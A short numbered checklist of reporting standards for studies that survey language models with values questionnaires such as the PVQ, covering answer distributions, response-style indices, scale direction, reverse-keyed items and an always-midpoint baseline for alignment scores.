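1. **The full distribution of answers to every item**, including refusals and unusable answers. The study should also state whether it recorded written answers, probabilities or ratings derived from text.
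2. **Style indices** for the models and the comparison group: the endpoint share, the midpoint share, the mean rating before recoding and the standard deviation within each respondent. The groups must have used the same scale.
3. **Results for both scale directions**, shown separately before any averaging. A large gap between the two directions reveals a preference for certain numbers or positions.
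4. **Separate scores for forward and reverse-keyed items.** In the data of Meyer and colleagues, the average size of the bias ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across models, which a single combined score would hide. If all the items are forward-keyed, the study should say that it cannot separate directional bias from the values.
5. **An always-midpoint baseline** for any alignment score. On the PVQ, this could be the better of two imaginary respondents, one who always answers 3 and one who always answers 4. If a model scores no higher than the baseline, its alignment score is not evidence that it shares people's values.
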